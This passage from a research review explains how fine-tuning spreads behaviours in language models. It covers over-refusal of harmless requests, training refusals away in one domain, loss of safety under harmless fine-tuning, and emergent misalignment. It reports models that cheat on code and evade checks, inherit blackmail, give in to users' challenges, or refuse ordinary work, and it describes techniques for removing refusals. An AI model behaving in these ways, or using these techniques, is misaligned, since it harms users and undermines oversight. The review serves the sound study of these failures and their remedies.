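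A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also classified 80–86% of knowledge cases correctly. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58–63% of safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. An unfamiliar name may also be such an easy sign of a knowledge refusal that the second classifier learned little else. This would be another case of correlated features, but in the classifier rather than the language model.

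The two kinds of refusal became clearly distinct only in the last layers. The shared direction made words such as "sorry" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. The difference between the two directions separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words about what information is available. Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning the model first settles on refusing and then on a reason.

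### Why the order of training mattered

Because the two kinds of refusal share a component, training on one can affect the other. Son and colleagues used one dataset to teach models to decline questions they couldn't answer, and another to teach them to decline unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones. In Llama-3-8B, they found effects in both directions.

| Training | Refusal of trivia questions | Correct trivia answers | Refusal of harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
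|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 17.2% | 63.1% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge only | 39.7% | 51.6% | 59.6% |
| Safety only | 32.3% | 48.5% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 30.5% | 57.5% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 49.5% | 42.2% | 74.8% |
| Both mixed together | 47.9% | 37.9% | 16.0% |

Training the model to admit ignorance more than doubled its refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Safety training nearly doubled its refusal rate on trivia questions, and also raised that rate in Qwen2.5-7B (from 24.5% to 40.0%) and Gemma-2-9B (from 12.2% to 41.9%).

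Safety training followed by knowledge training caused the worst over-refusal in all three model families. In Llama, it also lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 62.9% to 46.6%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses answers in general before the model has learned to be selective about what it knows.

The table suggests another reason, which is that the dataset used last had the most influence. The safety data taught the model to answer harmless prompts as well as to refuse unsafe ones, so safety training could correct the over-refusal that knowledge training had caused. When knowledge training came last, it brought the over-refusal back. Qwen shows the same pattern. Gemma fits less well, because it refused at least 69% of these harmless prompts after training on either dataset alone, but 32.4% after knowledge training followed by safety training.

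### From one kind of question to others

An earlier experiment shows that refusal can spread with little training. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base model Llama-3 8B on ordinary instructions plus up to 2,000 refusals. All the refusals answered questions that were about events too recent for the model to know or were unclear about time. The trained model also refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Its refusal rate on other kinds of question that a model should decline rose from about 40% to 50%. Both rates had begun to rise with only 200 refusals in the data.

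The spread stopped when the researchers added one contrasting example for every refusal. Each example was a question about a dated event that the model could answer because the event happened before its training data ended.

A simple model of refusal shows why contrasting examples matter. Suppose that

log-odds of refusing x = b + Σ wₖfₖ(x),

where b is a general readiness to refuse, fₖ(x) is 1 if the request has feature k and 0 if not, and wₖ is that feature's weight. Let p be the current probability of refusal. One training step on a refused request adds η(1 − p) to b and to the weight of every feature in the request. A step on an answered request subtracts ηp from b and from the weights of its own features.

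The request "How do I blow up a house?" has three relevant features: the words "How do I", the words "blow up" and an intention to destroy something. If the model almost never refuses at first, training on one example of refusing this request raises the log-odds of refusing it by about 4η, with η from b and η from each feature. The log-odds of refusing "How do I blow up a balloon?" rise by 3η, although that request is harmless.

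An ordinary answered request, such as one for a list of verbs, lowers b but doesn't change the weight on "blow up". An answered question about balloons lowers b and the weights on both phrases, but doesn't change the weight on destruction. Similarly, in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the model learns from answered questions about older events that a date in the question isn't itself a reason to refuse.

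### Harmless requests with dangerous words

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. A typical example in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) is "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. Framing can also make a harmless prompt sound suspicious. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of harmless requests that used role-play, hypothetical scenarios or other features common in jailbreaks.

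*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. One such request asks for help making a fake testimonial video. Making a video is harmless and "Can you help me" is an ordinary phrase, but in the training data a refusal follows both. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally.

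The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 that refused only 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After they trained it on the harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with answered examples from the Alpaca instruction set, it refused 71.4%. The rate fell as they reworded the requests to be less like the originals, down to 45.4% for the least similar versions. This is what we would expect if the model had learned to associate refusal with the harmless features.

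They then replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with only 248 answered requests built from the harmless parts.

| Harmless test prompts | Refused before training | Refused after training with Alpaca | Refused after training with matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General questions | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Prompts chosen to provoke over-refusal | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

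Surprisingly, a few hundred requests about filing cabinets and videos stopped a model from refusing mathematics. One possible reason is that the model could tell the harmful requests from Alpaca by style or subject alone, and happened to group mathematics with the harmful ones. With matched requests, the two groups differed in little except harmful intent.

Contrary to the paper's text, the matched set didn't return refusal to its original level. The model also complied with 2–8% of harmful requests on three tests, compared with at most 1.4% after training with Alpaca. Few models in use refuse nearly all school mathematics, so the experiment is better evidence for the cause of over-refusal than for how common it is.

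The wording of the refusals matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided typical refusals into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason that follows. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, varying only the form of the refusals. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and on one set of harmful requests.

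| Form of the refusals in training | Harmless prompts answered (XSTest) | Harmless prompts answered (OKTest) | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| Reason, then stock sentence | 60% | 54% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 72% | 5% |

The model trained on stock sentences and reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained on reasons alone gave instructions. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern, with a slightly larger rise in harmful answers.

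A stock refusal sentence barely changes with the request, so the model can learn to produce it from any cue that the harmful requests share, including single words. A reason that mentions counterfeiting fits only a request about counterfeiting, so the model has to represent what is wrong with the request to predict it. This also suggests why the position of the stock sentence mattered. At the start of the answer, the model has to predict it from the request alone, but at the end it can use the reason it has just given.

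Developers can also add harmless prompts that contain the misleading cues. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes 18 types of these prompts, including figures of speech, historical questions, satire and fictional violence. It keeps only prompts that the target model has already answered properly at least once, so training strengthens answers the model can already give.

### "I don't know" only when invited

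A model can also learn to refuse in response to an instruction rather than to the question. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, to make fewer false claims. On short questions, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, "I don't know" earned 0.1 and a wrong answer earned 0. A model that maximised this reward would guess whenever it had more than a 10% chance of being right.

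The models learned caution quickly. On trivia questions, MiMo's rate of wrong answers fell sharply within the first 40 training steps, but its accuracy didn't rise noticeably until later. The main training also taught Qwen3-4B to recognise many more unanswerable mathematics problems, raising its score from 5.5% to 74.2% in one version. The caution carried over to questions that call for long answers. On one difficult test of these, Qwen3-4B declined about 30% and MiMo about 20%.

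In a further experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had apparently learned to decline because of the instruction rather than because the question had no answer.

Including prompts without the instruction would not necessarily have prevented this, because in reinforcement learning a model can earn a reward only for answers it produces. If it rarely said "I don't know" without being invited, training had few such answers to reward, and correct guesses on questions without the instruction would have strengthened its habit of answering. The model would then have refused mostly when given the instruction, even though the same kinds of question appeared with and without it. As with the old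 bird names, examples of the task without the trait would have led the model to associate the trait with the cue instead of the task.

Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation or report how the original model scored without the instruction. They recommend that developers include the instruction in the system prompt, which works around the problem but doesn't teach the model to recognise unanswerable questions by itself. Jain and colleagues' models didn't need an instruction inviting them to refuse, because their supervised examples put a refusal directly after an ordinary question.

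## Removing refusal in one domain

A security company may want a model that answers questions about hacking but still refuses to explain how to build a bomb. If refusals on different topics share a component, training them away on one topic could remove them on others too. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tested this on two chat models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They removed refusals in one domain and measured refusal in seven.

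### Training against the model's own refusals

The researchers collected requests in the target domain, about 620 to 700 for each run, together with the model's own refusals of them. They then trained the model to make those refusals less probable. The loss is the DPO loss with a rejected answer and no chosen one:

L = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))),

where y is the refusal, π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the original. If r is the ratio π/π₀, the push against a refusal has a strength of 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). This is 1 at the start and shrinks as the refusal becomes rarer. With β = 1, a refusal that has become a hundred times less probable gets only 2% of the original push, which limits the damage to the rest of the model.

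The training data contain no harmful answers, and the loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead of a refusal. When the researchers asked Qwen whether to put a fork in a wall socket, the original model's answer warned against it. After training with a low-rank adapter, the model produced a web server's "403 Forbidden" message. The training refusals combined a decision not to help with the usual wording for it, and the model could lower the loss by dropping only the wording. The researchers had to update all of Qwen's weights to get it to comply.

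### Cybersecurity and physical safety

Mushtaq and colleagues ran the experiment once with cybersecurity as the target and once with safety (meaning physical safety). The table gives the percentage of test prompts that each model refused. For bias and toxicity, it gives the percentage of answers that were not biased or toxic.

| Domain | Mistral, original | Mistral, cybersecurity removed | Mistral, safety removed | Qwen, original | Qwen, cybersecurity removed | Qwen, safety removed |
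|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |

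Removing Mistral's cybersecurity refusals also removed about a third of its safety refusals, but left bias nearly unchanged. Removing its safety refusals had a much wider effect, and cybersecurity refusals fell almost as much as when training targeted them directly. Qwen showed the same asymmetry, but the comparison is weaker because only its safety run updated all the weights. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points in all four runs, so the models had not simply broken down.

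The domains started with different refusal rates, so log-odds give a fairer comparison than percentages. Removing safety refusals lowered Mistral's log-odds of refusing by 3.3 on safety, 2.9 on cybersecurity and 3.7 on bias. A drop in the model's general readiness to refuse would produce similar falls like these. But the change was partly specific to the subject, since the log-odds fell by only 1.4 on medical and legal questions and 0.4 on sensitive content. Removing cybersecurity refusals had an effect that depended much more on the subject, lowering the log-odds by 3.5 on cybersecurity, 2.2 on safety and 0.5 on bias.

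The training sets may explain part of this difference. The cybersecurity requests came from one benchmark and the safety requests from several. A model can more easily tie a change to a uniform set of requests than to a varied one, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of subject. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern, in which a tendency to answer rather than refuse, learned from harmless data, spread to harmful requests unless a surface cue could account for the training answers.

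The spread did not require harmful answers. Mushtaq and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on harmful answers written by other models. With safety as the target, this lowered Mistral's bias score to 45% and its cybersecurity refusals to 17%, slightly smaller drops than removing refusals caused. In Qwen, the harmful answers did more damage than removing refusals, lowering the bias score to 34.5%.

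### Similarity between domains

To test whether the spread was predictable, the researchers recorded Mistral's states before the training, at the last token of 200 prompts from each domain. They subtracted the average and took the direction in which the states varied most as the domain's "concept vector". They then calculated the cosine similarity between this vector and the states for prompts from the other domains. They used layer 5, where earlier work suggested that the model begins to decide whether to refuse.

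The cybersecurity vector was most similar to safety prompts, and the safety vector overlapped with all the other domains. This matches the pattern of lost refusals, as one would expect if training on one feature also affects others with similar directions.

The evidence is thin, however. Mushtaq and colleagues show the comparison for one layer of one model and give no correlation coefficient. Their method subtracts each domain's average before finding the main direction of variation, so that direction shows how the domain's prompts differ from one another and may miss what they have in common. The comparison also lacks harmless prompts on the same subjects, so similar wording could produce some of the overlap.

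Low similarity at an early layer wouldn't guarantee that two domains are independent either. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) examines what remains of a category such as fraud or violence after subtracting everything it shares with harm in general. It reports that this remainder can still induce refusal and can strengthen the general harm signal in later layers, even though the two are perpendicular at the layer where the researchers added the remainder.

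Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that different kinds of harm are linked. They found the weights that contributed most to a model's harmful answers but little to ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Removing at most about 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks. Removing weights found using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

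Post-training seems to create some of this structure. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answers were easier to remove without other damage in chat models than in their base models. In successive versions of Olmo 3 7B, harmful answers gradually became more separable from other abilities, especially after preference training. These weights produce harmful answers rather than refusals, so they don't directly explain Mistral's lost refusals, but they show that very different harmful subjects can depend on the same small part of a model.

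### Repair with retained refusals

Mushtaq and colleagues tried to contain the spread by lowering the probability of safety refusals while also training the model to imitate refusals from the other domains and ordinary answers from Alpaca. These retained examples provide a contrast between the refusals to remove and the behaviour to keep, which is missing when the training data contains only safety refusals.

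| Model and domain | Original | Safety refusals removed | Removed, with retained examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Mistral, bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Mistral, medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen, bias | 100 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen, toxicity | 100 | 71.0 | 83.0 |

Safety refusals stayed low, at 41% in Mistral and 16% in Qwen. Cybersecurity refusals recovered fully in Mistral and about halfway in Qwen, but bias refusals made up less than a third of their drop in either model. These are the best results from three mixing ratios.

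The retained examples worked better when combined with fine-tuning on harmful answers. Mistral's bias score returned to 96% there, and its cybersecurity refusals rose to 99%, well above the original level. Qwen recovered to 85% on bias and 75% on cybersecurity, but its general knowledge score fell from 71.7 to 63.0.

The retained set included refusals from every other domain in the test, so the experiment can't show whether refusals would survive in a domain the developer forgot to include, which is the case that matters most in practice.

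### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal

Models can also lose refusals when nobody is trying to remove them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on general instruction data and tested them on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

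The damage was consistently worse for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and with every harmless dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety data may have covered these subjects less well. They also suggest that the damage in general may occur because the models forget their safety training and because being helpful conflicts with being harmless.

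Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask why training on an unrelated task should affect refusal at all. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss of safe behaviour is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly a change in each direction affects the model's safe answers. Only a few directions have a large effect. Among billions of dimensions, a random update would barely touch them, so fine-tuning ought to be safe.

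Their explanation is that training follows a curved path. If g is the gradient of the new task at the start and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, the weights move in a short time t by about

−t g + (t²/2) H g.

Even if the gradient g has no component along the sensitive directions, Hg may have one. Movement along those directions then grows as t², and the damage depends on the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the early damage by 16, so a gradual process could look like a sudden collapse. Removing refusals in one domain is a simpler case, since the gradient presumably points along sensitive directions from the first step.

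The derivation assumes that Hg points that way. Springer and colleagues could not check this in real models because the calculation takes too much compute. Instead, they measured how much the finished weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. The overlap mostly distinguished the more damaging datasets from the others with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. Training also didn't always cause damage in their experiments. Llama-3.2-3B had a harmfulness score of 1.11 out of 5 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics.

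A few unusual examples in a harmless dataset can pull against safety training and make the damage worse, but they aren't necessary for it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety training. The models still gave unsafe answers to more than half of harmful requests, compared with 63–83% after training on 100 random examples.

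Guo and colleagues argue that the model still recognises harm, and that fine-tuning disrupts the last step, from recognising harm to refusing. When they replaced the final layer's activations with those from before the fine-tuning, they restored 96.9% of the model's original preference for refusing. This doesn't show where in the model the disruption began, because a model computes its next token directly from the final layer, and so the swap should restore nearly all of that preference whichever layer changed first.

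Cao and colleagues have better evidence on where the fault lies. At the last token of the request, their fine-tuned models kept the distinction between harmful and harmless requests intact. At the last token before the answer, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones in models that had lost refusals. This shift appeared between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, depending on the model, and was larger where compliance with harmful requests had risen more. So the fault seems to lie in how the model uses its recognition of harm, as Guo and colleagues propose, but it starts well before the final layer.

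If recognition survives, refusal should be easy to restore. Guo and colleagues found that, after training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers to zero. Qi and colleagues had less success mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data, where even 1,000 lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of unsafe answers only from 31.8% to 22.1%. The two studies used different models and tests, but the order of training may also matter, since Guo and colleagues trained on the safety examples last. They checked for side effects with general benchmarks, which would not show whether a model had begun to refuse too much.

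### Lost refusals and malicious answers

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread between domains emergent misalignment, but for five of the seven domains they measured only whether the model refused. Their models had learned not to refuse one kind of request and then did the same with others. None of the seven test sets consists of neutral questions like the ones the insecure-code models answered harmfully.

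The bias result comes closer to emergent misalignment because it concerns the content of the answers. In one test question, a user mentions a Buddhist friend and a Muslim friend and asks which is a religious extremist. The original Qwen rejected the premise, but after its safety refusals were removed, it suggested the Muslim friend. That answer is prejudiced, and the user had not explicitly asked for prejudice. But the right response to such questions is to decline to judge, so a model that has become less willing to decline will tend to name someone. Questions that contain enough information for a fair answer would help to distinguish prejudice from a reduced willingness to decline.

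The safety training may also have removed more than refusals. The judge's instructions count a harmless answer to a harmful question as a refusal, and the published examples include a warning not to step in front of a truck. If the training set contained many such warnings, the model learned to withhold protective advice. That is closer to training on bad advice than the word "refusal" suggests.

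Loss of refusal and misaligned behaviour can occur separately, as Betley and colleagues' jailbreak fine-tuning showed. In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B refused more often after harmful fine-tuning, by 3.8 and 2.5 percentage points, even though their misaligned behaviour increased substantially.

Loss of refusal and emergent misalignment can also occur together. When Springer and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on bad medical advice, its harmfulness score on dangerous requests rose to 3.65, compared with 1.38–1.77 after training on ordinary harmless data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) treats emergent misalignment itself as an erosion of earlier alignment. Erosion can't be the whole explanation, because training on insecure code also misaligned a base model that had no prior alignment training.

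Orgad and colleagues treated emergent misalignment as a separate failure and searched for the weights behind it separately. Removing those weights before fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment, but the model could still learn the narrow behaviour. In most cases, weights found with one narrow dataset also worked for another. Nobody has yet shown the corresponding result for Mushtaq and colleagues' models. Asking those models the eight standard questions would be an easy way to test whether losing refusals in one domain also makes a model give harmful answers unprompted.

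## What the cases share and which explanation fits

In each of the ten cases, training on one behaviour changed others that the training data didn't directly cover. The rates in the table come from different tests, so they show roughly how much the training spread in each case but can't be used to rank the cases.

| Case | Features that became linked | Stage of training | How far the behaviour spread | What weakened the link |
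|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Insecure code and harm to the user | Supervised fine-tuning | 20% of GPT-4o's answers to eight unrelated questions, 6% on a wider set | Requests that gave a legitimate reason for the code |
| Bad advice | Wrong answers and a toxic persona | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | About 60% of GPT-4o's answers to unrelated questions | About 120 good answers afterwards |
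| Code near toxic language | Insecure code and toxic language | Supervised fine-tuning | Answers about cults and gender roles in Gemma-2-2B | Removing the examples closest to toxic features |
| Harm in one format | Harmful content and conversational form | Supervised fine-tuning | Mostly prompts similar to the training prompts | Rewriting the data in another format |
| Cheating on code | Cheating and deception | Reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning | Bluffing and evading checks, with few harmful answers to general questions | Inoculation prompting |
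| Old bird names | Old names and a 19th-century persona | Supervised fine-tuning | General questions, such as how many states the US has | Modern bird names, which tied the persona to one user name |
| Inherited traits | A teacher model's answers and its faults | Supervised fine-tuning | Blackmail and date confusion, even after filtering | Another model's answers to the relevant prompts |
| Preference pairs | Preferred answers and giving in to users | Preference training | Olmo 3 gave up 32% of its correct answers when challenged, up from 12% | Answers from different writers |
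| Broad refusal | Harmful intent and harmless wording | Supervised fine-tuning | One model refused 96% of school mathematics questions | 248 harmless requests with matching wording |
| Refusal removed in one domain | Refusals in different domains | Training against refusals | Mistral's cybersecurity refusals fell from 67% to 10% after training on physical safety | Training on refusals from the other domains |

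The most dependable remedy was data that showed one feature without the other. A few hundred matched requests stopped a model from refusing mathematics, while 22,000 general examples had not. Deleting suspicious examples was less dependable, presumably because it doesn't show the model any alternative. So what a model learns from an example depends partly on which interpretations the rest of the data rules out. The main explanations differ on what it learns when several remain possible.

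### Four explanations

Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's perceived intent causes the spread. Nadaf develops this idea into the author-inference account. Writers' traits carry over from one subject to another, so a model that predicts text well should represent who is writing and use that representation on every subject. Fluent but harmful answers are evidence that the author is harmful, unless there was a good reason to give them.

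The model doesn't have to reason about the author for this to happen. Suppose that it predicts text as a mixture of possible authors,

p(y | x) = Σ πₖ pₖ(y | x),

where pₖ is how author k writes and πₖ is the share the model gives to that author. If each share depends on an adjustable score aₖ, with πₖ ∝ exp(aₖ), then

∂ log p(y | x) / ∂aₖ = P(author k | x, y) − πₖ.

A training step therefore raises an author's score in proportion to how strongly the answer suggests that author. Say a malicious author has a probability of 1% and would write insecure code half the time, while a helpful author would do so 1% of the time. One insecure answer raises the probability of the malicious author from 1% to 34%. If a teacher has asked for insecure code, both authors are equally likely to write it, so the probability stays at 1% and the gradient on their scores is zero. The account's distinctive prediction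 is that the effects of training on identical answers will spread differently when the context implies different authors.

In the spillover account of Minegishi and colleagues, training strengthens the features of the narrow task and also features with similar directions, in proportion to their cosine similarity. This account doesn't require the model to infer anything about who wrote the training data. If it is right, the spread should follow feature overlaps that researchers can measure before training. A legitimate reason for writing insecure code shouldn't reduce the spread much if the overlap lies in the code itself.

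*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) argues that bad behaviour spreads because a general solution is easier to learn than a narrow one. As Reddy and colleagues describe it, the general solution is more stable, reaches a lower loss and has more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues mention efficiency as another advantage, which could mean that the general solution needs less weight. If a general feature is three times as active on the training prompts as a narrow one, it needs only a third of the weight to have the same effect on the answers, so the narrow solution's squared weight is nine times as large. On this account, a narrow solution exists, but training won't find it without extra pressure, so changing the optimisation alone could change how far the behaviour spreads. The account explains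 why training favours a broad change, but not why the model becomes malicious rather than, say, careless.

The erosion account is that fine-tuning overwrites earlier safety training, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. If so, fine-tuning on harmless data should cause much of the same damage, and fine-tuning a base model should not cause it, because a base model has no safety training to lose. A fine-tuned model should also misbehave on the same questions as the base model it came from.

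The author-inference and ease-of-learning explanations can overlap. In the mixture model, training can fit insecure code either by increasing the malicious author's share of the mixture or by teaching the helpful author to write insecure code. Author inference describes the first change, and ease of learning concerns which of the two changes is easier to learn.

### Blocking the persona directions

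Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct are the most direct attempt to separate author inference from accumulation, the broader view that misalignment spreads as a by-product of optimisation. To find directions in the model's internal states that represent the author, Nadaf had the model write an answer under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then ran the model on that answer twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction that described the same speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so differences in the internal states reflected the description of the speaker.

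Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference in each of four domains, including code. The sets overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random directions. Only 18% of the shared part overlapped with directions Nadaf found the same way for style, so it wasn't simply a writing style.

Blocking the persona directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised misalignment to 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. Adding a random direction of the same strength caused no misalignment.

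Blocking also reduced the score for the trained behaviour from 0.902 to 0. This is a serious problem, because the intervention may have removed the model's ability to give bad advice at all, rather than the link between bad advice and other harm. The score can't be used to tell which happened, because Nadaf calculated it from the same alignment ratings as broad misalignment, and anything that made every answer look aligned would bring both to zero. Nadaf didn't test whether the blocked model could still portray a bad character on request.

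The directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.565 with a known assistant direction, so a more ordinary possibility is that they simply control whether the model acts as an assistant. Nadaf removed that overlap and repeated the experiment, and misalignment was still zero.

When Nadaf blocked the directions only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by about a third. The finished model may have other ways to produce harmful answers, though blocking at that stage may also be a weaker intervention.

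These results show that structure already in the model can carry broad misalignment. Nadaf argues that they support author inference over accumulation, but the spillover account also assumes that the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning and predicts that blocking them will prevent the spread. To tell the accounts apart, an experiment has to vary what the data imply about the author.

### Changing what the data imply about the author

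In GPT-4o, the security-class control gave the result that author inference predicts. The experiment with speaker labels is stronger evidence. Training a base model on the same insecure code caused ten times as much misalignment when the writer was labelled "Assistant" as when the label was "User_2". Overlap between insecure code and toxic language can't explain that difference unless the label also changes how the model represents the code.

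In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, however, the security-class request gave no protection. Nadaf attributes this to scale, because misaligned answers were too rare in these runs to show a small difference. This is plausible because insecure code has weak effects in many open models. But the only remaining evidence for intent in this model is a small difference in the probabilities of prewritten answers after the first training step.

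Nadaf also tested spreading the same amount of bad data across more subjects. If the model is drawing conclusions about an author, bad advice in four domains should be stronger evidence than the same amount in one. Someone who gives reckless advice only about medicine may just be ignorant of medicine, but reckless advice about medicine, money, sport and code suggests that the person is reckless in general.

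Training on bad data from all four domains together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 units, compared with 115.6 when Nadaf trained four separate adapters and added them together. Harmless data from four domains raised it by 115.2, so about nine-tenths of the increase had nothing to do with bad data. When Nadaf subtracted the change in the probability of good answers, the advantage of joint training reversed. Models trained on four domains gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for those trained on one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and a mixture of only code and finance reached 41.0%.

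Nadaf concludes that spreading bad data across subjects makes it more harmful. The evidence for that is weak, but nothing in these results suggests that doing so makes it safer.

### Looking for a narrower solution

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training on the same data could reach a different solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the rate smoothly, and others repeatedly raised and lowered it, which can move a model from one solution to another. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the financial data better than the other and was also less misaligned in general.

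The largest such advantage was about 17 points out of 100 on 24 versions of the standard questions, but this seems to have been mostly noise. It was only about 4 points on 200 ordinary user questions. Runs that fitted the financial data better were generally more misaligned. Zhang and colleagues therefore found no narrow alternative, as the ease-of-learning account predicts.

Their search doesn't rule out such an alternative. A schedule changes the path of training, but none of these schedules penalised changes outside finance. Schreiber and Goldstein did get close to a narrow result with insecure code by stopping training early in some models and using a very low learning rate in GPT-4o. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can quickly learn to write a few kinds of security hole, whereas risky financial advice is advice to a person and has more in common with the test questions.

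Another of Nadaf's measurements limits what "easy" can mean. If nothing resisted a change in the model's persona, moving the weights in that direction should barely affect its existing behaviour. Nadaf moved the weights a distance ε and fitted the resulting loss to

loss ∝ εᵏ.

The exponent k describes how the loss rises with distance from the bottom of a valley. An ordinary valley has k = 2, and a larger k indicates a flat floor. Nadaf got 2.001 for the persona directions and 2.002 for random ones, and the valley was about seven times as steep along the persona directions. So if broad misalignment is easy to learn, it is because the persona directions help a great deal in fitting the training data, not because moving along them barely changes the loss. Nadaf measured these directions in the weights of three models that were already misaligned, and hasn't shown that they correspond to the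 directions in the activations.

Attempts to block misalignment with softer penalties also provide evidence against any explanation in which a single overlapping direction causes all of the spread. According to Nadaf's summary, a penalty on one trait's direction failed because training produced the same effect through other directions, and a penalty on misalignment latents stopped working on the second pass through the data. In a 7-billion-parameter model, steering away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

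### Signs of a link before fine-tuning

If bad behaviour spreads through existing overlaps, those overlaps should be detectable before fine-tuning. Reddy and colleagues compared weight updates and found little sign of such overlap. Before fine-tuning, insecure code was closer than secure code to harmful answers only 55% of the time in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and less than half the time in Mistral. The match became closer after fine-tuning, especially in Mistral, and they conclude that the relationship emerges only after the model has become misaligned.

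Nadaf reports a link at the first step, but this may not contradict the Qwen result. Nadaf's effect size corresponds to about 54% on the same scale, very close to the figure for Qwen. The two studies used different comparisons, so the match may be a coincidence, but both suggest that any link specific to bad data is weak at the start.

The stronger signal after fine-tuning is hard to interpret. By then the model has learned to write insecure code, so a secure example would push it back towards its old behaviour. That alone could make secure code look less like the harmful answers, even if the two kinds of harm had nothing else in common.

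The signal also varied between models. The fine-tuned Mistral matched insecure code with harmful answers 83% of the time even when Qwen had written the answers. The fine-tuned Qwen did so only 25% of the time when it processed Mistral's harmful answers, meaning that secure code was usually the closer match. An "evil" direction shared by all models would not produce that result.

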